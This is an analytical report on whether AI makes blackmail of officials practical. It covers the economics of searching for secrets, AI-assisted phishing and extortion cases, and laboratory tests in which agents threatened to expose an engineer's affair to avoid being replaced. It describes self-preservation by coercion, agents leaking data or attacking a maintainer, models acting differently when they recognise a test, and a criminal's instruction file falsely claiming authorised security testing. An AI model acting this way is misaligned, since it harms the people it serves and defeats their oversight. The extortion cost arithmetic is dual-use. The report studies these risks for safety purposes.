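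A larger demand also requires a more damaging secret. Someone might pay $500 to avoid an awkward conversation at home but would need a far stronger reason to rig a contract, because rigging it would be a crime and would give the blackmailer a second, worse secret. A search that is good enough for petty extortion may therefore turn up very little that would change a vote or a ruling.

None of these experiments tested whether a model can judge which secrets would give someone leverage over their owner. They checked whether a supposed password or number was genuine. To test a judgement about leverage, researchers would have to know how the owner would respond to a threat, and they can't ethically threaten someone to find out.

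### False alarms

Even an accurate search makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose an attacker searches the records of 10,000 people, of whom 5% have a serious secret. The search has a recall of 90%, so it finds nine in ten of the real secrets. It also has a false-alarm rate of 5%, which means that it wrongly flags one in twenty of the people who have none. These figures are illustrative, and they give the following result:

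| | Serious secret | No serious secret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

More than half of the people the search flags have done nothing serious. The reason is that there are 19 times as many people without a secret as with one, so a small error rate among them outweighs a high success rate among the others. In general, if *s* is the share of people with a secret, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

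precision = (*s* × *r*) ÷ (*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

In the example, this comes to 0.045 ÷ 0.0925, or about 49%. Lermen and colleagues use the same formula for linking accounts, but add a term for cases where the person has a hidden account and the system picks the wrong one.

Carlini and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched a million random images from LAION, a public collection of five billion images from the web. Their model flagged 210 as showing sensitive financial information, but when the researchers checked, only 12 did. Most of the others were stock photographs or generic images, such as pictures of mock credit cards. The model wrongly flagged only about one image in 5,000, but 94% of its flags were wrong because images showing sensitive financial information were so rare. At roughly a cent per image, each correct find cost more than $800.

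A model can make such a mistake on any of the thousands of emails in a mailbox. If it wrongly flagged one email in 5,000, and its errors were independent, about half of all blameless people with 3,300 emails would have at least one flagged. To reduce that share to the 5% in the example, the model would have to check each flagged email against the rest of the mailbox.

An attacker can also tell the system to flag only the clearest cases. If that cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5% and the recall to 50%, the search would correctly flag 250 people and wrongly flag about 48. The attacker would lose 200 real secrets, but about five in six flags would be correct. For account linking, Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had an account to find, their method could still identify at least 9% of those people at 90% precision.

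### Who can afford mistakes

For a criminal who wants money, threatening someone who has no real secret costs little more than sending an email. Suppose the criminal writes to all 925 people in the first example, and only a tenth of the 450 with real secrets pay, at $2,000 each. The criminal collects $90,000. If searching each mailbox costs $20, the search costs $200,000 and the criminal loses $110,000. At $2 a mailbox, the search costs $20,000 and the criminal makes a $70,000 profit.

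Carlini and colleagues' formula also subtracts the cost of breaking in. The criminal has $70,000 left after the search, so the scheme makes money if breaking into the 10,000 mailboxes costs less than that. Whether it can work at all depends on the price of reading the mail. The calculation leaves out the 475 people who received a baseless threat, who matter to the criminal only if one of them helps the police find the sender.

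Even a wrong analysis can help criminals extort companies. Lawyers at the firm Kennedys say established ransomware groups have begun sending victims AI-written reports on the legal trouble the stolen files could cause (Snape, 2026, *Ransomware’s new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims*). One report listed the highest theoretical penalties, regardless of what kind of data the thieves had. Some reports may be based on guesses about what data that type of company normally holds. They can still cause panic, because in the first days after a break-in the company often doesn't know what was stolen.

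An individual is harder to bluff. An official accused of an affair knows immediately whether it happened, and if it didn't, has no reason to comply and little reason to hide the threat. A failed bluff matters little to someone who wants $2,000 from whoever will pay, but it is a serious problem for a campaign to influence decisions across a government, which has to stay secret for as long as the decisions matter. One baseless threat reported to a security office can expose the officials who are already complying.

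An attacker of this kind would therefore threaten far fewer people. No one has tested whether a search for secrets could match the 9% recall and 90% precision from the account-linking research, but if it did, the attacker would find 45 of the 500 real secrets and wrongly accuse five people. An intelligence service could reduce the errors further by having analysts check each case. At an hour per person, one analyst could check all 925 flagged people in about 23 weeks, whereas reading the 10,000 mailboxes by hand, at a day each, would take around 40 years. AI would let a small team do work that no service could previously have staffed, though the work would still require skilled people.

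A misaligned AI in a single office could read the mail at no extra cost, since the office already pays for that, but it could not pick the easiest targets out of 10,000. On the same assumptions, 19 officials in 20 would have no serious secret, and when the AI did flag something, it would be wrong about half the time. Its only way to check might be to read more of the same mailbox. If it threatened someone by mistake, that person would have no reason to keep quiet and might have the authority to switch the system off.

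## Writing tailored threats: what criminals have done with AI

An attacker who has found an official's secret still has to write a message convincing enough to make the official act. Language models could write cheap, personalised messages to politicians as early as 2023. Criminals have since used the models to write extortion demands, but the best-documented cases are threats against organisations, which differ from officials in important ways.

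### Personalised messages

An early test on officials involved spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages tailored to their recipients. In *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) collected the Wikipedia page of every British Member of Parliament elected in 2019 and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to turn each page into a short biography. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote emails to more than 600 MPs, posing as constituents who wanted the MP to open an attached report. One GPT-4 email mentioned the MP's languages and trade-union family.

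Hazell put the cost of writing each email with AI at a fraction of a cent, and estimated that Anthropic's Claude could write 1,000 of them for $10 in under two hours. At that price, an attacker would pay $100 for 10,000 messages, while having AI read 10,000 mailboxes would cost thousands of dollars even with the cheapest models of 2026.

The emails never went to the MPs, so Hazell could only judge how realistic they looked. Later studies asked readers to judge phishing emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of participants rated AI-written emails that drew on public social media posts, and another rated ordinary phishing samples. The AI emails scored 4.17 for realism and the ordinary ones 3.77. Participants were less suspicious of AI emails that were more personal.

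*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) compared messages with different amounts of workplace detail. Participants found the most personalised ones the most convincing, but details that were wrong, vague or inappropriate made them suspicious. An attacker who relies on a model's guesses about a mailbox therefore risks raising suspicion with a mistake. Both studies surveyed people's opinions, which may differ from what they would do with a real email.

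*Engineered Persuasion* also found that as messages became more personal, participants who didn't intend to click became less likely to report them than to delete them. If officials treated blackmail the same way, better-tailored threats would be less likely to reach the police. But officials may respond differently because, unlike a phishing attempt, blackmail still threatens them after they delete the message.

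### Persuading someone and threatening them

Models are also very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems shifted participants' views on British policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

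The AI's advantage in the policy debates came largely from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

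Skill at persuasion is of little use to a blackmailer, who threatens to harm officials if they act on their opinions and doesn't need to change what they believe or want. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but a blackmailer needs only one, and the official already knows whether it is true. The typical policy conversation also lasted 14 minutes and was with a paid participant, whereas an official may never reply to a blackmailer.

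Persuasion and threats also differ in how long their effects last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A threat can stay effective for as long as the blackmailer has the material. But a failed threat, unlike a failed argument, leaves the target with a crime to report.

An AI model could help a blackmailer show that the threat is real, choose a demand the victim can meet, and keep up an exchange for days. A criminal used Claude for some of this work in 2025.

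### The 2025 extortion campaign

In August 2025, Anthropic described a campaign of break-ins and data extortion. One criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic also says demands occasionally exceeded $500,000.

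The criminal decided to extort money and gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions. The file set out preferred methods and priorities for choosing targets, and falsely claimed that the work was authorised security testing. Within those instructions, the AI searched for vulnerable systems, helped break into them, and decided which data to take. It then read the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand.

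The AI also wrote the ransom notes. Each one quoted the victim's financial figures and number of employees, and warned of penalties under the regulations for the victim's industry. The notes gave deadlines of 48 to 72 hours.

For each victim, the AI wrote a "profit plan" listing several ways to make money from the data. The criminal could extort the organisation, sell the data to other criminals, or extort the individuals whose records were in it. Anthropic published a simulated example of one, based on an organisation that receives donations. The example plan suggested threatening to reveal how much major donors had given, and included a range of demands per person. Another option was to extort the organisation and the individuals at the same time.

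Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid, or whether any individual received a threat. It is also unclear how much the criminal edited the AI's drafts, and whether the criminal or the AI proposed the option of targeting individuals. The campaign shows that AI can prepare tailored demands against many organisations in a few weeks, but not how well those demands work.

It is also easier to work out how much to demand from an organisation than from a person, because its accounts show what it can afford and the law sets many of the penalties it would face. *Out of the Crypt*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how criminals exploit this. European data-protection rules give a company 72 hours to report a breach, and criminals use the deadline to press it to settle quickly. Unit 42 puts the average cost of data-theft extortion at $5.08 million,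 so a six-figure demand can look small by comparison.

A model can look up figures like these, but no document lists what an official would do to keep an affair from a spouse. Extorting individuals also takes more work after the threats go out, because a list of a thousand donors could require a thousand negotiations, compared with 17 for 17 organisations.

The same Anthropic report describes a case closer to profiling individuals, in which someone on a Russian-language hacking forum showed how they had used Claude to analyse data that malware had stolen from people's browsers. Claude sorted the websites each person visited into categories, ranked them by how often the person visited, and profiled the person's habits and interests. Browsing records can reveal things that people never put in an email, such as visits to a gambling site or searches about an illness. Anthropic presents the profiles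 as a way to choose victims for later attacks, and mentions no threats against the people profiled.

### Vibe extortion

Criminals with much less skill have also used models to write their demands. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* describes a criminal who had stolen sensitive data but had no plan for getting paid. A language model wrote them an extortion strategy with deadlines and pressure tactics. The criminal then recorded a video threat in bed, visibly drunk, reading the script word for word off a screen. Palo Alto's Unit 42 calls this "vibe extortion", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Low-Skilled Cybercriminals Use AI to Perform "Vibe Extortion" Attacks*.

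Unit 42's investigators concluded that AI had made the attacker look "professional enough to be dangerous" without making them any smarter. A model can supply a coherent threat, but the victim also has to believe that the blackmailer can carry it out and will keep quiet if paid. The video suggests this limit, since a blackmailer who appears drunk on camera gives the victim little reason to trust a promise of silence.

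In another case, Unit 42's negotiators noticed that an extortionist's replies were unusually consistent in tone, grammar and speed. Unit 42 thought the replies might come from templates or from AI, but could not tell which. If a model was writing them, it was handling the negotiation, which takes people the most time after the demand is sent. One criminal could then negotiate with many victims at once, as a campaign against individuals would require.

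### Criminal cases in 2026

Threats to expose data were already replacing older forms of extortion. Criminals encrypted files in 78% of the extortion cases that Unit 42 handled in 2025, down from around 90% or more in the previous four years. Europol also found that threats to release stolen data increasingly accompany cyber-attacks, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol warns AI, encryption are reshaping cybercrime's dark web economy* (2026).

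Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, the group that later threatened the FBI, copied more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the provider to pay. In another break-in, they used AI agents for nearly all the work and took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company. Another criminal, a Russian speaker, sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of one victim's data, either as a ransom or from a buyer.

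Anthropic doesn't report what any of them earned. It says people still chose the targets, decided how to make money and reviewed the results. AI had taken over much of the work in between, as in the campaign a year earlier.

Other criminals used AI to talk to many people individually. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps where about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. The studio hired real people for video calls. It made money by charging users to send messages, and Anthropic reports no blackmail.

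OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT to run romance scams and to impersonate law enforcement. The American blackmail ring of the 1960s relied on both kinds of deception. AI could make it easier to draw people into compromising conversations, so an attacker wouldn't have to search a mailbox for an old secret. But the ring needed its victims to meet someone in person, and the dating apps still needed human staff to reassure suspicious users.

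### Officials among the targets

None of the cases in Anthropic's two reports involved a blackmail demand to an individual official. Government bodies were among the victims in 2025, but the ransom notes went to the organisations. In 2026, several operations targeted officials and politicians by name and carried out the steps that would come before a threat.

In one of these, Anthropic linked the operator with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator used Claude to compile personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and several journalists, and files on United Nations investigators who had criticised the UAE. In another, Russian-linked hackers targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials as part of a wider espionage campaign.

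A French-speaking hacktivist working alone attacked European political parties and organisations connected with them. The hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets and took records on party members and donors, along with a mailbox of 15,000 messages. The hacktivist used Claude to build a search engine that combined the stolen records with tens of millions of rows from older breaches, including health identifiers and data from the justice system. Anyone who found the site could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

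The operation that came closest to preparing blackmail was based in China. Its operators had Claude write files on religious leaders across Asia, including Catholic cardinals and figures in the Tibetan administration in exile. Each file had a place for scandals and another for *zhuāshǒu*, a Communist Party term for leverage over a person. Anthropic says a unit that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month.

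This is evidence that a state-aligned organisation considers AI useful for collecting leverage on large numbers of named people. Anthropic reports no threats based on the files and does not assess how often the model identified something that would have influenced the person.

In another Chinese operation, an operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to write to people in Syria who might be able to inform on Uyghur fighters. The model drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The operator had looked for people who were in financial trouble or had family still in Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities could put pressure on relatives. The approaches Anthropic describes offered payment. A blackmailer who didn't speak an official's language could use a model in the same way.

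The lack of a known blackmail case may mean that attackers have not tried it, or that developers cannot see it. A developer can monitor only its own models, and a criminal can run an open model on a private computer. Anthropic also cannot track most operations once the material leaves its platform, and it published only the cases it considered most notable. If an official gave in and kept quiet, the case might never be reported. But some officials do report threats, so a large campaign would be hard to hide.

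### Faked evidence

Blackmailers who have no compromising material can fake it. In 2024, extortionists used doctored images in emails to officials in Singapore. Blackmailers who fake evidence don't need to break into anything or search a mailbox. They can also target officials who have nothing to hide, since almost every politician has published photographs of their own face.

Officials know when an image of them is fake, but they may still fear that others will believe it. An accusation without evidence is easy to doubt, whereas a realistic video might convince a spouse or an employer. The extortionist's leverage depends on how many people would believe the fake and how quickly the official could disprove it. A candidate two days before an election has much more to fear than a civil servant who would have weeks to answer an internal inquiry.

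In the political cases of 2026, the people behind false material intended to publish it and demanded nothing from the target. Anthropic found that operators linked to a Turkish technology company, who were selling election manipulation as a service, had used Claude to fabricate intelligence files on a Malaysian opposition politician. Someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Unlike a smear, blackmail requires the target to believe that paying will stop it, which is hard to promise when the blackmailer can produce a new fake at any time.

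When fakes are common, blackmail that uses genuine material is also weaker, because an official can claim that a real recording is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real politicians' scandals and then saw a response that the researchers had invented. In some versions, the politician dismissed the story as misinformation.

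Those denials raised support for the politician, including among people who favoured the other party, and worked better than an apology or silence. But they worked mainly against written reports and did little against video, so a blackmailer with a folder of emails would have a weaker hold on a politician than one with a recording. The researchers ran the experiments before realistic AI video became widely available, so video may have lost some of that advantage.

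The participants were also members of the public judging politicians they had never met. A spouse can ask to see a phone, and an employer can check its own mail server. Many mail systems also attach a digital signature that lets outsiders confirm a leaked message is genuine. A tax inspector accused of taking bribes has to convince investigators rather than voters, and investigators would soon reject a claim that the emails are fake if the bank records matched them.

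If people eventually stop trusting images, real and fake photographs will be about equally useful for blackmail, and paying to search thousands of mailboxes for real ones will make little sense. Real secrets will still give blackmailers one advantage, because an official can expect an investigation to clear them of a fake but has to worry about what it will find if the secret is real.

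## Whether an AI agent would blackmail on its own initiative

The criminals who used AI for extortion in 2025 and 2026 decided to make the threats themselves and used models for part of the work. An AI agent might also make a threat nobody asked for, to protect itself or achieve another goal. Most of the evidence comes from blackmail tests, in which researchers put an agent in a simulated workplace where it can protect itself or its goal by threatening to expose someone's secret. The closest known case outside the laboratory is an agent's public attack on a software maintainer in February 2026.

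### The tests of 2025

Anthropic described the original test in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report it published with the model in May 2025. The researchers told Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It then read emails implying that the company would soon take it offline and replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the change was having an extramarital affair. Opus 4 often sent messages threatening to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead.

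How often Opus 4 attempted blackmail depended on how the emails described its replacement. When they described a more capable system with the same values, Opus 4 still attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values. Anthropic's earlier models also attempted blackmail in a noticeable share of runs, though less often.

A month later, Anthropic published results for 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, an agent oversaw the email of a fictional firm called Summit Bridge. Some versions gave the agent the goal of serving American interests, and the firm planned to replace it with a model with different values. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the software developer Simon Willison reproduces rates from these results, each based on 100 runs.

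| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% (adapted scenario) |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% (adapted scenario) |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% (adapted scenario) |

The figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from Heise's *Study*, and the figures for the adapted scenarios come from iAfrica, which reports that o3 and o4-mini had misread the original prompts. The 96% rate that many journalists reported, including Nolan (2025) in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, is therefore the top of a very wide range, and it applies to one staged situation. To estimate how often an agent in a real office would blackmail someone, we would also need to know how often an agent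 encounters both a threat to its goal and a secret about the person behind that threat. Anthropic knew of no real case at the time.

The threats followed from the models' reasoning and were not random errors. Heise quotes GPT-4.5's reasoning that it had to act at once to get the deletion postponed. Another transcript includes a model's reasoning that using the affair could count as blackmail, but that its assigned goal mattered more.

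### A dilemma with the answer in view

The researchers built the test so that Opus 4's only alternative to blackmailing the engineer was to accept its replacement. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, called the test "highly contrived". When Opus 4 had other options, such as emailing pleas to the decision-makers, it strongly preferred them.

Anthropic agreed that it had deliberately closed off the ethical options, but argued that safety training should hold even when an agent has no acceptable way to reach its goal, and that in the tests it didn't. An agent in a real office could also run out of ethical options, since a minister who has decided to change suppliers can ignore its objections. But the tests began with those options already gone, so they don't show whether an agent that had spent a week sending polite objections would then turn to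 threats.

In later simulations, agents could simply refuse the work. In the research-project simulation run by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11 and GPT-5.5 in 7, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 always told the team what they had done. Agents will therefore sometimes override the people they work for even when they could refuse instead. None of the interference that Lynch and colleagues describe there involved a threat to expose anyone.

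Critics also point out that the test made the secret hard for the agent to miss. Anthropic conceded that its prompts placed many important facts side by side, which may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the rule that a gun on stage in the first act must go off by the last. A model that has learned from countless stories may use the affair because it appears in the prompt. Other parts of the prompt also pushed the agent towards blackmail. *Thought Branches* (2025), which reuses the scenario, reproduces instructions that give the agent a private scratchpad and tell it to analyse how its situation affects its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

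The Enron experiment showed that models can notice an affair without much help, but the researchers had asked the model to describe an employee's contacts, and it had nothing to gain from the answer. The blackmail tests gave agents a reason to use a secret but didn't make them look for it. A stronger test would hide the two facts among several thousand dull emails, give the agent ordinary work, and count how often it noticed the secret, connected it with the replacement and acted on it. Each step would probably lower the rate, but it is hard to guess by how much.

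### Playing a part

Perhaps the models treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and wrote what usually comes next. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Teaching Claude Why*, which investigated why the Claude 4 models had behaved so badly. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, and its developer then trains it to be helpful and harmless. For Claude 4, nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that when Claude was acting as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from the original text, which includes a great deal of science fiction about AI systems that turn on people.

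In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave it another name than when it was called Claude. The other name apparently moved it further from the character that Anthropic had trained. But it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude, so the name change can't fully explain the misbehavior.

Another result from 2025 fits the idea that the models were following a story. In a scenario that Anthropic called highly unrealistic, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the agent could cancel the call to the emergency services. According to Willison, seven of the ten models in the published results cancelled the call in more than half of their runs. It is easier to believe that they were following a story than that most of the leading models of 2025 were prepared to kill.

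Even if the model was role-playing, that is not very reassuring, because an engineer who receives a threat is under the same pressure either way, and businesses often give their assistants names and personalities. Later work by Anthropic also suggests that the behaviour depends on more than the scripted scenario. The researchers found patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to emotions such as desperation, and could strengthen or weaken them. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Strengthening the desperation pattern raised that rate, while strengthening a pattern for calm lowered it.

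Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything. A model trained on human writing has probably learned that desperate people take extreme measures. If so, an office crisis that no researcher staged could activate the same pattern.

### Recognising the test

Tests may overstate the risk of blackmail if the model is role-playing, but they may also understate it, because a model that recognises a test (evaluation awareness) may behave well during it and differently in real use.

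In the 2025 study, Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it said in its reasoning that the situation was real than when it said it was a test. This is only a correlation. In a given run, the same factor may have led the model both to blackmail and to treat the emails as real.

Newer models recognised tests so often that the scores became hard to use. In about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested, according to Fortune (2025), and Anthropic said it needed more realistic scenarios. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 soon afterwards, it did not publish full results from its blackmail suite. In the system card, which Willison quotes, Anthropic said that the model had often identified the scenarios as tests, and that the company did not trust the results to represent behaviour in a real emergency.

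Researchers can test how recognizing a test affects a model's behavior by suppressing that recognition. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an early attempt by Anthropic, which found internal patterns for fake or suspicious content that became active when the model read the blackmail emails. When Anthropic suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more.

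A more precise experiment in 2026 used the Jacobian lens, a method described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish. The lens identifies patterns inside a model that represent words it is working with but has not written. While the model was reading the emails, before it had produced any output, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude’s unspoken thoughts* reports that when the researchers erased the patterns for recognising a test, the share of runs in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

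The experiment shows that the earlier score of zero was partly an effect of the test. Thirteen runs in 180 is about 7%, far below the 96% for Opus 4 a year earlier, so Sonnet 4.5 seems to have improved. The true figure could be higher, because the model may have recognised the test in ways the researchers didn't erase. It could also be lower, because erasing the patterns may have disturbed something else that was keeping the model from blackmail.

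Even a 7% blackmail rate would matter for a model that many governments use. Suppose 5,000 offices use it, and in 1% of them, or 50 offices, the agent learns that it will be replaced and that the person responsible has a secret. If it behaved as it did in the experiment, we would expect three or four threats.

### Training the behaviour out

Kutasov and colleagues also tested ways to stop the behaviour. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Before this training, the average was 22%.

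The researchers first trained the model on scenarios much like the tests. Each scenario gave the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The training data consisted of about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%.

The researchers then kept the same kind of scenario but changed how they produced the responses. They added instructions that led the model to think through its values and obligations as it wrote, and removed those instructions before training. In the new responses, the assistant made the same choice as before but explained why. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

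In a dataset that looked nothing like the tests, a user faces a moral dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule to achieve something reasonable, and asks the AI for advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, while training on near-copies of the tests had taken roughly 85 million tokens to do the same. In one transcript of the blackmail test after this training, the model considers whether to use the affair, tell the leadership about it, raise concerns about the schedule or accept the decision, and chooses to accept it.

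In a separate experiment that measured only blackmail, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories were not specifically about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the researchers expect more of the same material to lower it further.

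The blackmail test is useful because it samples a model's broader tendency to harm people when harm would serve a goal. Training on close copies of the test can teach the model to behave well when it faces shutdown and knows a compromising secret, while leaving that tendency in place in situations that look different. The score then drops to zero, and the test no longer detects the tendency that remains.

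Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of the tests lowered the test scores but did not improve the results of a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on such copies, reached a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% without training on the copies.

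A model that has only learned not to threaten engineers over affairs could still resort to blackmail as an official's agent, because it would meet many situations that look different. It might learn that a parliamentary committee plans to cut its budget or that a regulator intends to restrict the model, and the secret might be an undeclared payment.

Better training data may not fully solve this. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to tests it doesn't resemble, but they call their methods only part of the solution. They tested a limited set of situations, so they can't rule out that Claude would still do harm on its own initiative in others. They also experimented mainly on Claude Sonnet and Haiku models, and warn that the methods may become less effective as models grow more capable.

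### Models in 2026

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario with four newer models: GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast. None resorted to blackmail in 24 runs, and none leaked files in another 24 runs of a corporate espionage scenario. Many of the blackmail responses hit their length limit before the model stated a final decision, but in every one of those the model had rejected blackmail in its reasoning up to that point.

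Six runs per model are too few to rule out blackmail. A model that blackmailed someone in a third of all runs would still have about a 9% chance of not doing so in six. The paper also warns that the scenario has been public so long that developers' training now covers it, and that a real test would need harder, less familiar scenarios.

Lynch and colleagues looked for such scenarios in the summer of 2026, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In one simulation, an assistant at an AI company discovered that a public safety claim was misleading, and the leadership told it to drop the matter. Claude Opus 4.7 then sent confidential information outside the company without permission in 3 of 20 runs. Six other models did so once each, and another six never did, for a total of 9 in 260 runs, or about 3%. These agents exposed something that other people wanted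 hidden, as a blackmailer does when carrying out a threat, but they did it to correct a false claim and asked for nothing in return.

The models were much more willing to do harm when a user asked them to. In all 20 runs of the simulation about the founder closing his startup, DeepSeek V4 altered records that could serve as evidence against him. Grok 4.3 did so in 19 runs and GPT-5.4 in 17, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

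The closest case to blackmail in the study also began with a user's request. A fictional board member wanted a colleague's vote on an executive's pay and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for confidential material about the colleague. Gemini found a restricted personnel note in the files about an undisclosed relationship with a former subordinate. It told the user that she now had "immense leverage" and drafted a veiled threat, explaining that outsiders would read the message as harmless. Gemini acted only after the user asked for material, so an ambitious official with an obliging assistant may be a more immediate danger to other officials than an assistant that acts unprompted.

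Lynch and colleagues developed the scenarios partly using particular models, so the rates can't be used to rank the models. Both studies also predate the newer models that several of the companies released in the second half of the year.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh rejected code that an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun had submitted to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that he helps maintain. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad permissions and tools for acting on its own. It researched Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word blog post attacking him, as he recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

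At first nobody knew who owned the agent, so Shambaugh looked for clues in its public activity. It had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept up that pace, but the record can't show whether somebody had told the agent to retaliate before it started or sent it a message while it was running.

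The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and claimed to have given it very little guidance, mostly in replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and afterwards told the agent only to act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

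The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to hold strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and to champion free speech, but also not to be an asshole or leak private information. Nothing in the file called for attacks on anyone, and it contained none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

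In The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without its operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. As evidence of autonomy, he cites the speed of the research, factual errors typical of a language model, and the agent's later apology, which a person trying to cause trouble would have had little reason to write. But nobody can verify the operator's account or the personality file, and the operator could have sent the agent messages at any time. Even if the agent acted alone, Shambaugh can't tell whether the operator or the agent wrote the combative lines in the file, since the agent was invited to edit it.

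Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision, but it was reputational pressure, not blackmail. The agent published the post without first offering to withhold it if Shambaugh met a demand. Once the post was online, accepting the code would not have undone the damage. The agent may have been trying to make him give in to avoid further attacks, but none followed.

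The case still matters for officials because Shambaugh had a small amount of authority and an agent attacked him personally for using it, much as a rejected applicant might attack a planning officer. If his odds are right, the agent probably did this without a researcher removing its other options or showing it a secret. It had no secret to use, so it researched him to find material. An agent with access to his private messages would have had more material, although this one had instructions not to leak private information, and the case can't show whether it would have followed them.

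The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Even a company that monitored its own model closely might have seen only a few harmless requests.

### From one threat to a campaign

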